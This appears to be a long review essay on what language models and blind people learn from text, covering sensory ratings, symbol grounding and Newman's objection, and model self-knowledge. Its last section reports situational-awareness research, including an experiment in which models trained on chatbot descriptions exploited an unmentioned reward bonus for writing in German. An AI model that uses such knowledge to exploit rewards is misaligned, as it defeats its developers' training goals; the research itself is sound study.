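People may not mention a property even when it is easy to describe. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, searched a 750-million-word collection of film and television subtitles for the same 30 animals. For 23 animals, the colour mentioned most often was not the typical one, as with "white elephant". Only a quarter of all the colour mentions were typical. The poor results for colour are therefore what we would expect if blind people do learn from descriptions, because reporting bias makes the descriptions misleading. But this objection does not explain the results for the giraffe and the hippo, which are the better evidence for inference.

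Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan, in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* (2019), argued that people might not need to infer anything. Similarities between the animals' word vectors correlated significantly with how blind and sighted people had sorted the animals by shape, texture and colour, though much less for colour than for shape. The vectors also predicted, well above chance, whether an animal has fur, feathers, scales or bare skin. Lewis and colleagues add that even if blind people do reason from kinds, they have to learn the kinds somewhere, and the vectors contain those too.

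Kim, Elli and Bedny answered in *Reply to Lewis et al* (2019) that they had never denied that language was the source, and that their question was how people learn from it. Blind and sighted people agreed more with each other than with the vectors on every property, and the vectors produced errors that no person made, such as assigning feathers to goldfish. They also pointed out that the vectors did best on shape, the property that follows most closely from an animal's kind.

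Both sides therefore accept that language contains the information, and the goldfish error is better evidence about word vectors than about text. Anyone who has read that goldfish are fish and that fish have scales can work out that goldfish have scales, but comparing two static vectors doesn't combine the two statements.

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), tested for inference with a question whose answer people are unlikely to have memorised. They asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours an object probably has. The 60 objects formed pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. Both groups estimated more colours for objects whose makers would want them to be colourful, and the blind participants gave this as their reason. One said that fairy tale books are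 for children, and colours get a child's attention.

On average, a blind participant's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for a sighted participant. Estimates from GPT-4, which the researchers describe as a text-only version, correlated at 0.50 with both groups and included at least one very odd guess, about scrapbooking tape. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 reasons about makers' intentions or relies on having read far more descriptions than any person could. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan et al., 2026) argues that a powerful enough learner would acquire many of the causal structures behind human thought from language itself. If so, a model could learn from text how to make inferences as well as learn facts.

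### How blind people know that blue is cold

Some knowledge about colour consists of associations, such as red with heat. In *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, Van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021) reanalysed data in which 12 people born blind and 20 sighted people had rated nine colours on 17 scales, such as cold to hot and calm to angry. The researchers scored the same colours on the same scales by semantic projection.

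With vectors built from fiction, a one-standard-deviation difference in the text score was associated with a difference of 0.68 standard deviations in sighted people's ratings and 0.46 in blind people's. Vectors from a much larger web collection predicted the ratings less well. The researchers suggest that fiction contains more phrases like "blue with cold" or "green with jealousy". If they are right, the vectors partly reflect conventions that even sighted people learn from language.

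To find out where the associations came from, they deleted sentences from the fiction and built new vectors. Removing every sentence that contained both a colour word and one of the adjectives made no meaningful difference. Next, they asked 100 students to name things that fit both a colour and an adjective, such as something red and fast. Removing the sentences that contained any of the 242 most common answers sharply reduced the effect. So "red" and "fast" seem to be linked through other words, much as "ski" links the winter months. Some of the drop could come from having less text, and removing the same number of sentences at random would test this.

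### What blind people have besides language

Blind people can touch and hear things and ask other people questions, so they are not a pure case of learning from text. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (2025) notes that people can learn size and shape by touch as well as by sight. Colour is a cleaner test because, as Hauptman and colleagues point out, it has no counterpart in touch or hearing.

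Direct contact seems to matter. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025), blind and sighted people described things with silent gestures. Blind people gestured relatively less often for animals and for objects too large or distant to handle, but not for objects people can hold. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (2025) reports that blind and sighted people also disagree more about how similar two birds or two mammals are than about how similar two places are, such as a swamp and a bay. Animals may therefore be an unusually hard case.

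The evidence is mixed on whether word statistics predict blind people's answers better than sighted people's, as one might expect because blind people depend more on language. Van Paridon and colleagues found that they predicted sighted people's answers about colours better, perhaps because the blind participants agreed less among themselves. *Embodied language of emotions* examined which parts of the body people associate with emotions. Italian word vectors correlated at 0.38 with the answers of people born blind, 0.37 with those of people who had lost their sight later, and 0.29 with those of sighted people. The higher correlation for blind people therefore doesn't depend on never having seen.

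These extra sources mean that a blind person's success doesn't prove text would have been enough. Nor does failure prove that text lacks the information, because no one reads as much as a language model. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, mention an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. Half of the blind participants in earlier work that Hauptman and colleagues cite called bananas yellow and polar bears white, whereas GPT-4 correctly identifies the axolotl, a salamander, as pink.

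### How language models rate the senses

Xu and colleagues asked four language models to rate about 4,400 words on 18 features, with the same instructions that people had received in two large surveys. A typical question was how much one experiences a flower by smelling it. Six features concerned the senses, including the sense of one's own body, and five concerned movements of body parts. The other seven, which the researchers class as non-sensorimotor, included size, pleasantness and how easy something is to imagine.

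People don't fully agree on such ratings, so the researchers compared each model's agreement with individual people to the agreement between one person and another. The table counts the features on which they found no evidence that the model did worse:

| Model | Trained on images | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
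| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Neither text-only model matched people on any of the senses or on movement. GPT-3.5 did well on size, which fits the earlier evidence that text is enough to rank things by size. Xu and colleagues suggest that models did worst on movement partly because writers describe it less often.

*Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* (Carter, Keller and Hoffman, 2025) reviews several studies that trained programs to predict, from word vectors, how people rated 535 concepts on 65 features. The studies found a similar pattern, with social and causal features generally easier to predict than sensory ones. Among the sensory features, shape was fairly predictable, while brightness and speed were not.

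Carter and colleagues suspected that static vectors lose sensory details that matter only in some contexts. They compared vectors for a word alone, such as "charcoal", with vectors for the word in a phrase that named a property, such as "the brightness of charcoal". Even with BERT, the context didn't improve the predictions, which were very good for shape and modest for brightness. They cite other work in which context did help, so the benefit may depend on the task.

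Context matters when a word has several meanings. Trott and Bergen (2026), in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, had people rate how strongly 112 ambiguous words relate to the senses and to movement. Each word appeared in four sentences, which used it in different senses, such as a wooden table and a data table. They conclude that ratings of isolated words mostly reflect the more common meaning. GPT-4's ratings in context agreed reasonably well with people's. People agreed less with each other about movement (a typical correlation of about 0.5) than about the senses (0.64), so a low correlation between a model's movement ratings and the human average partly reflects disagreement among people.

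### Whether training on images helps

If images account for the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, GPT-4's lead should be larger on features closely tied to sight. Xu and colleagues found this pattern. The strength of a feature's link to sight, as rated by people, accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 across the 18 features, and for 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

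That suggests images help, but GPT-4 and Gemini differ from the older models in many other ways, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of images. In their comparison with individual people, GPT-4 also improved on taste, which a photograph can't show directly. GPT-3.5's agreement with people about taste was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with each other, while GPT-4's was only 0.05 below. Either something besides images helped, or images help less directly. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, propose testing other senses separately, for example with models trained on sounds.

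It is also unclear which models were trained on images. Xu and colleagues count GPT-4 as trained on images, whereas Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained only on text. If that version did learn from images, its guesses about colourful objects are not evidence of what can be learned from text alone.

A cleaner comparison pairs a text-only model with an image-trained model built directly on top of it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, gave such pairs 1,400 multiple-choice questions without pictures. One question was whether frying or steaming fish is louder, and another was whether your elbows are higher than your hips when your hands are behind your back.

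| Text-only model | Score | Score of the image-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.0% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.3% | 63.9% |

The image-trained versions scored 2.3 points higher on average, while the larger Qwen2 model beat the smaller one by 13 points without any images. People scored 86 per cent, and the best of the 30 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, scored 69 per cent. These scores are out of date, but the small gain within pairs is still informative. The gain may understate what images can teach, since the developers added images to models that had already learned from text. Some questions, such as which way a 7 faces after a 45-degree turn, also test spatial reasoning rather than what one learns by looking.

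In another test, Yang and colleagues checked whether the vector for a sensory word such as "small" was closer to its synonym "little" than to its opposite "big". BERT, trained only on text, did best overall, with 72 per cent correct. But on words related to sight, CLIP, which learns by matching pictures to captions, did best, with 75 per cent against 70 for BERT. What a model learns from images may therefore depend on how the training connects them to words.

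### Missing facts and missing experience

None of these tests measures experience, since a model could state with perfect accuracy how strongly people associate lemons with taste without ever tasting anything. Low scores can show only that a model lacks certain facts or fails to use them, and more text, pictures or human answers might correct either problem.

Training on human ratings can correct much of a language model's disagreement with people about how words relate to the senses and movement. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) started with GPT-4o-mini, whose ratings agreed poorly with people's. For sight, the correlation was −0.08, although this model can process images. They then trained it further on human ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on 1,572 others. Correlations rose above 0.8 for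 seven of the eleven senses and movements. Taste improved least, from 0.36 to 0.56, probably because people rated most words near zero for taste, which left the model little to learn from.

Training on human ratings gave the model no new sense, but it did more than shift the model's ratings up or down, which would have left the correlations unchanged. The human ratings added outside information, as labels do for a linear probe. But the model could apply that information to new words, so it must already have contained much of what distinguishes a word like "shouter", which people associate with hearing and the mouth, from other words. Training on question-and-answer examples instead of ratings helped much less.

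A low score can therefore reflect how a model uses its information. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models two kinds of task. In one, the models rated 751 nouns on features such as colour and taste. The best model's correlation with human ratings was within about 0.1 of the correlation between groups of people, and larger models did better. That gap is much smaller than the one Xu and colleagues found for the senses, although it is an average that also includes non-sensory features.

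The other task was to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". The researchers sorted the answers into categories such as sensory details, feelings and word associations, then compared how often models and people used each category for each word. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38, while the estimated correlation between groups of people was 0.97. Models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and neither model size nor training on images closed the gap.

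Something similar happens with people. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables, but the same participants didn't use colour when they sorted them into groups.

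## Whether structure alone can fix what words refer to

Even if text had none of these gaps and a program could correctly recover the distance between every two cities, the program would still have only a table of names and numbers. Whether the table determines which name belongs to which city depends partly on how regularly the cities are laid out.

### Matching names to dots

Imagine that a program has worked out the distances between three towns, Ka, Lo and Mi, from text in an unknown language. A reader has an accurate map that shows the same towns as unlabelled dots. If each town is 400 km from the other two, all six ways of matching the names to the dots fit perfectly, and measuring the distances more precisely wouldn't help.

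Now suppose the distances differ. In the text, Ka is 300 km from Lo and 400 km from Mi, and Lo is 500 km from Mi. On the map, dots 1 and 2 are 400 km apart, dots 1 and 3 are 500 km apart, and dots 2 and 3 are 300 km apart. These are the distances that each matching would imply:

| Ka, Lo, Mi are dots | Ka–Lo (should be 300) | Ka–Mi (should be 400) | Lo–Mi (should be 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 400 | 500 | 300 |
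| 1, 3, 2 | 500 | 400 | 300 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 400 | 300 | 500 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 500 | 300 | 400 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 300 | 500 | 400 |

Only the fourth matching gets all three distances right, so the reader can label the map although nobody has pointed to a town.

But the reader already knew that the numbers were distances and that the names belonged to the towns on her map. Without that knowledge, 3, 4 and 5 could be the hours that three friends spent on the phone with each other, and she could match Ka, Lo and Mi to the friends just as well.

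### Newman's objection to Russell

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general version of this problem in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). The philosopher Bertrand Russell had argued a year earlier that people know the qualities of their own perceptions but only the structure of what causes them. Newman compared this knowledge of structure to what a blind man could learn about a picture from a description.

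Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired off so that two members of one are related exactly when their partners in the other are. In Newman's example, we draw a dot for each person in a group and join two dots with a line if those people know each other. The drawing has the same structure as the group, although dots are nothing like people.

Four people form a ring if each knows two of the others. Four spoons can form a ring too, if we declare that spoon 1 is "linked" to spoon 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 1. The claim that some relation arranges four things in a ring is therefore true of any four things. Newman showed that the same holds for every structure and every number of things. If all we know about the world is that some relation gives it a certain structure, we know only how many things it contains. *Is Structure Not Enough*, a paper on this argument, adds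 that we would then need observation only to discover the number of things, because the rest follows from logic.

Newman argued that requiring a real relation, rather than a mere list of pairs like "linked", doesn't solve the problem, because real relations are also easy to find. He took four events named *a*, *α*, *β* and *γ*, and a structure that relates the first to each of the others but relates no other pair. "Named in letters of different alphabets" is a real relation that holds between exactly those pairs. Russell could say that only important relations count, but Newman thought that importance would then have to be a basic property of the world, which he considered absurd.

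Newman's solution was to accept that people know at least one relation directly, such as the nearness of two events in space and time. He warned that once we accept this, it is hard to explain why we couldn't know other things directly too.

*The Vector Grounding Problem*, by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, applies the objection to language models. A relation-preserving mapping between a model's vectors and some part of the world isn't enough to make the vectors refer to that part, because such mappings are trivially easy to find.

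The objection doesn't make the maps from newspapers trivial, because Louwerse and Zwaan checked them against real positions on the ground. *Newman’s Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman’s Objection!* similarly argues that knowing the structure of particular relations is far more informative than knowing only that some relations exist, which reveals just how many objects there are. Even so, that structure doesn't identify the objects being related. In the newspaper studies, however, the researchers chose distance as the relation to compare. A learner with only the newspapers would need another way to find out that the layout it had produced was a map.

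### Matching words to pictures without labels

One reply is to give the learner a second table of similarities. Suppose that Bender and Koller's octopus has also seen thousands of unlabelled photographs. It could work out which photographs resemble each other, then look for the matching between words and pictures that makes the two tables agree. Nobody would need to choose a relation for it, because it would compute similarity for both words and pictures. The world is irregular enough that a wrong matching of thousands of items should rarely fit well. If this worked, a model could pass the test that Bender and Koller call ridiculous, which uses unlabelled photographs of dogs.

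Words can be matched between languages by structure alone. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, cite a program that translated between languages by lining up their word vectors, without being told which words correspond. But the vectors for each language came from people writing about much the same things, so matching them is easier than matching words to pictures.

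Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, tested whether text and images contain enough information for such a matching. They took GloVe vectors for words and built similar vectors for objects in about 9 million photographs, based on which objects appear together. They then made matchings with different numbers of mistakes, up to 10,000 for each number, and measured how well the two similarity tables agreed under each one. The table shows the correlation between the share of concepts matched correctly and the agreement of the tables:

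| Number of concepts | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.98 |

Good agreement is almost no evidence that a matching is right when there are only ten concepts, but it is an excellent guide when there are 300, because each concept then has many more similarities that set it apart. This is again Landauer and Dumais's point about weak constraints. Roads and Love also note that concepts could not be matched if they were all equally similar to one another, as with the three towns at equal distances.

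Roads and Love didn't search for the best matching, so these figures don't show how many words a program would have matched correctly. The search is a serious problem because the number of ways to match 300 concepts has 615 digits.

The best-fitting matching may also be wrong. Roads and Love scored how rarely wrong matchings fit better than the right one, from 0 if they all did to 1 if none did. With ten concepts the score was 0.50, about what one would expect if the right matching fit no better than a typical wrong one. With 59 concepts it was 0.945, so some wrong matchings still fit better. These are probably nearly right, because swapping two similar things, such as a pear and an apple, reduced the agreement by only 0.16 per cent on average, compared with 1.31 per cent for things of different kinds, such as a pear and a violin.

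People and programs had already labelled the objects in the photographs, and Roads and Love used the labels to count which objects appear together. They didn't use the labels to match words to objects, but the labels had already divided the pictures into things that have English names. The octopus would have to make that division itself. Roads and Love also report a relatively high score for vectors computed from pixels, but they still used one picture from each of a set of categories people had chosen.

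### Do models of text and images converge?

Matching words to what they refer to would be easier if models trained on text and models trained on images came to represent the world in the same way. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that this is happening. They found that larger language and vision models overlap more in which items they represent as similar, and they suggest that both are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

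Later studies support part of this. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) finds that language and vision models converge on distinctions that fit human judgements. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) objects that most of the evidence is overall correlations, which don't show where the agreement fails. It adds that the hard cases are those where small differences matter. This is a serious problem for reference, because a word that could mean either "pear" or "apple" doesn't have a fixed reference.

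*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues in newer language models, despite doubts, provided that the test captions are clean and informative. But text and image models still agree with each other much less than two models of the same kind do. The usual measures also depend on the number and width of a model's layers, so the scores need a baseline for comparison.

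*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) offers an explanation for the partial agreement. It proves that under certain conditions, separately trained models learn the same representation up to a rotation, meaning that rotating one model's whole set of vectors makes it match the other's. The models must train on pairs of examples that show the same state of the world, and both kinds of data must depict the same world. Ordinary language models instead learn by predicting the next word, which may be why they align with vision only partly, and mostly because of their size. A text model with 109 million parameters, trained on such pairs, aligned better with vision than language models 660 times larger.

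*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested whether the shared structure affects what models do. For each word, it found the vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, mostly aligned these vectors between language and vision models. When the researchers took a word's vector from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to one region of an image inside a model that handles both images and text, that model's output named a different object there. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although the second model had also learned from text.

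In all the tests that use captions, the researchers already know which caption belongs to which picture. So a high score shows that the right matching fits well, but not that a learner could find it without help. Researchers also needed known pairs to find the rotation between language and vision models.

A perfect matching between words and pictures would show that nobody has to label the pictures. That would be surprising, but it is a weaker result than showing that text alone fixes reference, because the learner would also have the pictures. *The Vector Grounding Problem* raises the further objection that lining up word vectors with image vectors connects one set of representations to another without explaining how either came to be about the world.

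Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A model trained to continue these recordings would have rich links between words, sights and movements, but like a language model, it would have only data produced by people. On this view, pictures are closer to the world than words are, but the difference is one of degree.

### Meaning as a word's role among other words

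Piantadosi and Hill question whether meaning depends on reference. "Justice" has a meaning without any object to point to, and so does "aphid-sized accordion", even though no such thing exists. Even the meaning of a concrete term like "postage stamp" doesn't depend much on what stamps look like. People would still recognise a stamp made of clear glass, or one that was only a radio tag inside the envelope, because a stamp is roughly whatever people buy and attach to a letter to have it delivered.

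"Meaning without reference in large language models" (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues that a concept's meaning comes mainly from its conceptual role, which is how it relates to other concepts. The concept of a postage stamp, for example, is tied to the concepts of payment, letters and delivery. A language model can learn many of these relations because people's concepts shaped the text it was trained on. On this account, one can tell what a model means by a word only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not by looking at its training data.

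The most serious objection, from *The Vector Grounding Problem*, is that indefinitely many networks of concepts are coherent, and something outside the network has to determine which one suits our world. For example, if a distant planet were an exact mirror image of Earth, its libraries could contain the same books as ours, word for word, except for reports of a few particle physics experiments. Most people there would also write that their heart is on the left, but their "left" would be our "right". The word would have the same role in both sets of books, so its role can't determine which direction it refers to.

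Piantadosi and Hill can accept much of this, because they treat reference as an optional part of a word's role, important for some words and not others. They also grant that the octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like. Their account therefore works better for "justice" or "postage stamp" than for words like "Memphis" or "north", whose meaning is mostly the place or direction they refer to.

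### Reference through causes and history

Other philosophers accept that words refer to things but deny that each speaker needs contact with what a word refers to. Pavlick gives the example of her grandmother, Jean Pavlick. Readers who never met her grandmother can refer to her once they have read her name, because they learned it from someone who knew her. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar argument by Mandelkern and Linzen, that the words of a language model trained on a community's writing may refer to things because that community's words do.

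*The Vector Grounding Problem* sets two conditions for an internal state to refer to something. The first is that the state must carry information about that thing through a causal chain, which may be long. Language models can meet this condition because people who live in the world wrote their training text. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium also depend on such a chain.

The second condition is needed because a state can carry information about something without representing it. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't be wrong about fire, as a representation can. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore require that evolution, learning or training selected the state because the information it carried was useful. Carrying that information is then the state's function, and the state misrepresents when it fails to do so. They think chatbots can meet this condition when developers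 train them further on human judgements of whether their answers are true. They suggest more tentatively that training to predict text may be enough in narrow domains such as board games.

This account avoids Newman's objection by specifying which relation matters. Newman also relied on something like causal nearness, but he was asking what people can know, so he needed them to know that relation directly. Reference may require only that the causal chain exists. A learner could then refer to Chinese cities without being able to tell that they are cities.

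The main difficulty is to say whether a model's state has the function of tracking things in the world, what people believe about them, or what people say about them. Text about Memphis carries information about both the city and what journalists write about it. Human raters reward answers they believe, so training favours any mistake they share. One could therefore argue that the model's states have the function of tracking what people say or believe, not how things are. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves allow that the contents of these states may be partly "alien" and not match human concepts.

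Critics also doubt that reference of this kind amounts to much. A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 summary objected that people also tune simple automatic controllers until their states guide successful behaviour. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what reference achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding, though Coelho Mollo and Millière never claimed that it was evidence of understanding. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (2026), Cojocariu argues that the problem remains unsolved, but agrees that the kind of grounding that matters here is a direct connection to things in the world.

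### What an anchor adds and how few are needed

An anchor from outside the text can do two separate jobs. One is to identify the relation. If a reader learns that Ka is a particular town, she has reason to think that Lo and Mi are towns as well and that the numbers are distances, not hours on the phone. The other is to choose between matchings that fit equally well. How many anchors this takes depends on how symmetrical the structure is:

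| Structure, recovered without error | Matchings that fit | Anchors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Three towns, all distances different | 1 | 0 |
| Three towns, two distances equal | 2 | 1 |
| Three towns, all distances equal | 6 | 2 |
| Twelve months, evenly spaced on a circle | 24 | 2 |

The months can start at any of twelve points around the circle and run in either direction, which gives 24 matchings. If we know where January is, only the direction is unknown. The position of any other month except July then determines the direction, since July is opposite January either way.

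These small numbers assume that the learner has a complete and accurate picture of the world to match the words against. If it has to place the words on a blank map, it needs the locations of three cities. Longer vectors require more known pairs. Fixing a rotation between two sets of 300-number vectors generally takes about 300, though fewer if most of the variation lies in a few directions. Errors in the structure increase the number needed. Even so, 300 is a small share of a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words.

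Pavlick describes an experiment in which her group's prompts gave language models a few examples of what words refer to. One set of examples covered the primary and secondary colours and 54 shades of pink and red. The largest models could then often name colours far from any of these, such as navy. They did significantly better than chance but were far from perfect. The models may have been helped by memory, because many web pages list colour names beside their numerical codes.

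The group's test with directions is harder to explain that way. The models saw small grids made of text characters, with a few examples of which position counts as north or left. *The Vector Grounding Problem* reports that GPT-3, the largest model tested, could apply the examples to new grids even when the researchers had rotated the whole world. The usual convention that north is at the top then gives wrong answers, so the model had to get the orientation from the examples.

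## What text teaches a model about systems like itself

A language model that has read about ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini may have learned a lot about chatbots without learning which one it is. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland et al., 2023) illustrates this with an example adapted from philosophy. The actor Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt.

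He lacks an indexical fact, a fact about which person, place or moment is one's own. Berglund and colleagues call a model situationally aware only if it knows how developers build and test models like it, can recognise which stage of that process it is in, and applies this knowledge to itself. Text can teach the first in detail. Recognising a test or today's date also depends on clues in the prompt.

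### What the text contains and what it leaves out

Research papers explain how developers train and test models, code repositories hold the programs that do it, and product documentation, news reports and novels describe what AI systems do or might do. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) searched a large collection of web text for terms related to AI and for stories about hostile non-human minds. Their search flagged 9.3 per cent of the text, although much of that may mention AI only in passing.

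Companies keep many details of their training methods private. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that their experiments, which follow the best public understanding of one such method, may not match what the leading companies do. A model can't learn these details from published text if specialists can't find them there.

Developers also collect most of the text before they finish the model, so that text can't describe the finished model. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models which of them had written a given passage. In one case GPT-5 dismissed "gpt-5" as a fake name, reasoning that OpenAI hadn't released such a model, which was presumably true when its training text ended.

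A model can still infer a good deal about itself from the kind of thing it is, as people born blind infer facts about an animal from the kind of animal it is. Nearly all language models learn by predicting text, so a new one probably did too. But a model can't infer its name, its size or the date its training text ends this way, just as someone can't infer that swans are white from the fact that they are birds.

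Reporting bias, which leads text to overstate how often bananas are green, also affects text about AI. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) points out that the chatbots in training text overwhelmingly behave well, while experts who discuss them dwell on how easily users can trick them into breaking their rules. Discussions of future, far more capable systems focus heavily on the risk that they will turn against people. A model could therefore learn a much darker picture of AI from commentary than from example conversations.

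### Models that give the wrong name

Text about earlier models can lead a new one to misidentify itself. In December 2024, five of eight answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 identified it as ChatGPT, according to Neowin's *DeepSeek-V3 has a problem*. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found similar confusion in 7 of 27 models. It also lists reports that GPT-4 identified itself as GPT-3, and that Google's Gemini-Pro, when asked in Chinese, identified itself as Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu.

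One explanation is that the model gives the most likely name for a chatbot based on its training text. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that almost all early models called themselves ChatGPT because they had no other example of an AI assistant. The post says this effect should weaken as text about other assistants accumulates. The most likely name can also depend on the language. *Who do LLMs self identify as*, another LessWrong post, notes that Chinese text from a language model is much more likely to come from DeepSeek, and that even Claude has sometimes claimed to be DeepSeek or Qwen.

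Another explanation is distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's answers and it learns the other model's name along with its skills. Li and colleagues reject copying as the cause because the confused models' outputs differed clearly from those of the models they claimed to be. This is good evidence against a relabelled copy of ChatGPT but weaker evidence against distillation, since a model could learn the name from a modest number of ChatGPT's conversations and still write differently.

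Direct questions have become a weak test. When Bai and colleagues asked ten models "Who are you?", nine named the right family every time, and GLM-4.5 said it was Claude half the time. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) therefore hid the question inside stories, pictures and unrelated tasks, and pressed further if a model avoided answering. The 16 models they tested directly claimed a false identity in 0 to 82 per cent of conversations, depending on the model.

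The share of false claims fell from 61 to 11 per cent between two successive versions of Kimi and from 74 to 14 per cent between two of Qwen. General text about AI is unlikely to have changed enough between versions to explain this. Krishna and Jain suggest that the developers strengthened the models' training about their own identity, but they haven't confirmed it. Some of the improvement could also come from models declining to answer, because a refusal doesn't count as a false claim.

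Knowing a name doesn't enable a model to recognise its own writing. Bai and colleagues asked ten models which of them had written a 500-word text, and the models were right about one time in ten, no better than chance. They named a GPT or Claude model 97.7 per cent of the time, although those models had written only 40 per cent of the texts. Where the models' written reasoning was available, it often linked good prose with these famous families, which suggests that reputation influenced their answers more than style did.

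### Acting on a description

To give a correct account of itself, a model may have to use facts that it learned in training but that are absent from the prompt, sometimes by combining facts from separate documents. This is called out-of-context reasoning. Berglund and colleagues tested it by training GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots. One of them, Pangolin, answered questions in German, and another, Aardvark, responded to the name of a country with its international calling code.

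The descriptions contained no examples of the chatbots' replies. In the test, the prompt named a chatbot and asked a question, such as one about the weather, without saying how that chatbot answers. When the prompt named Pangolin, the model had to reply in German. In a harder version, the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot. One set of documents said which company made Pangolin and another said that Pangolin speaks German, so the model had to combine the two facts.

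| Training on the descriptions | Prompt mentions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chatbot | 2% |
| One sentence per chatbot, copied 300 times | Chatbot | 6% at most |
| 300 paraphrases per chatbot | Chatbot | 17% |
| Paraphrases, with examples of three other chatbots | Company | 9% at most |

Copying the same sentence made no reliable difference, but rewording it did. This suggests that models learn more from facts about AI that many people have written about in their own words than from a specification that websites repeat verbatim. The successes were uneven. A model that performed one task perfectly and failed the other six would score 14 per cent, so an average of 17 per cent could come mostly from a few easy tasks. The 9 per cent in the last row came from a different model, LLaMA-13B, but GPT-3 models given only the company's name also answered in German most of the time with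 one version of the prompt.

Accuracy rose with model size. Even small models could recall a description when asked, but they were much worse at acting on it.

Descriptions can also change what a model learns later. In another experiment, a smaller LLaMA model received up to one point for a positive film review and ten more for writing in German, though the prompt never mentioned German. Models trained on descriptions of Pangolin soon wrote 88 per cent of their reviews in German. Models trained on the same documents without those descriptions never obtained the bonus.

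### Working out an unnamed city

The Pangolin documents state that Pangolin speaks German. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn a fact that no document states. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos labels such as "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 on answers comparing each with 500 known cities. One answer gave the distance from City 50337 to Santiago as 11,800 kilometres.

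All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no close neighbour could reveal the answer. The researchers also added random errors of up to 200 kilometres to stop the model from matching a distance it had memorised. The paper's abstract mentions only distances, but about half of the training examples gave compass directions instead.

Afterwards, with none of these examples in the prompt, the model named the right city 56 per cent of the time on average, compared with 20 per cent for picking one of the five at random. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked to choose a common food in City 50337 from a list that included dishes from nearby countries, it gave the correct one a probability of 57 per cent on average.

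As with maps drawn from word counts, the city can be located only by combining many imprecise relations. One distance places it somewhere on a circle around Santiago, a few more narrow it to a small area, and the rest help average out the errors. The closest parallel is Recchia and Louwerse's test, which fixed 49 American cities in their true positions and had a program locate the fiftieth.

But GPT-3.5 had much more to work with than a program that counts words. Its training examples stated distances in kilometres, whereas newspapers reveal them only through which names appear together. It had already learned about Paris and the 500 known cities from earlier text. The prompt also stated, in training and in the test, that the labels stood for real cities, so the model didn't have to infer this.

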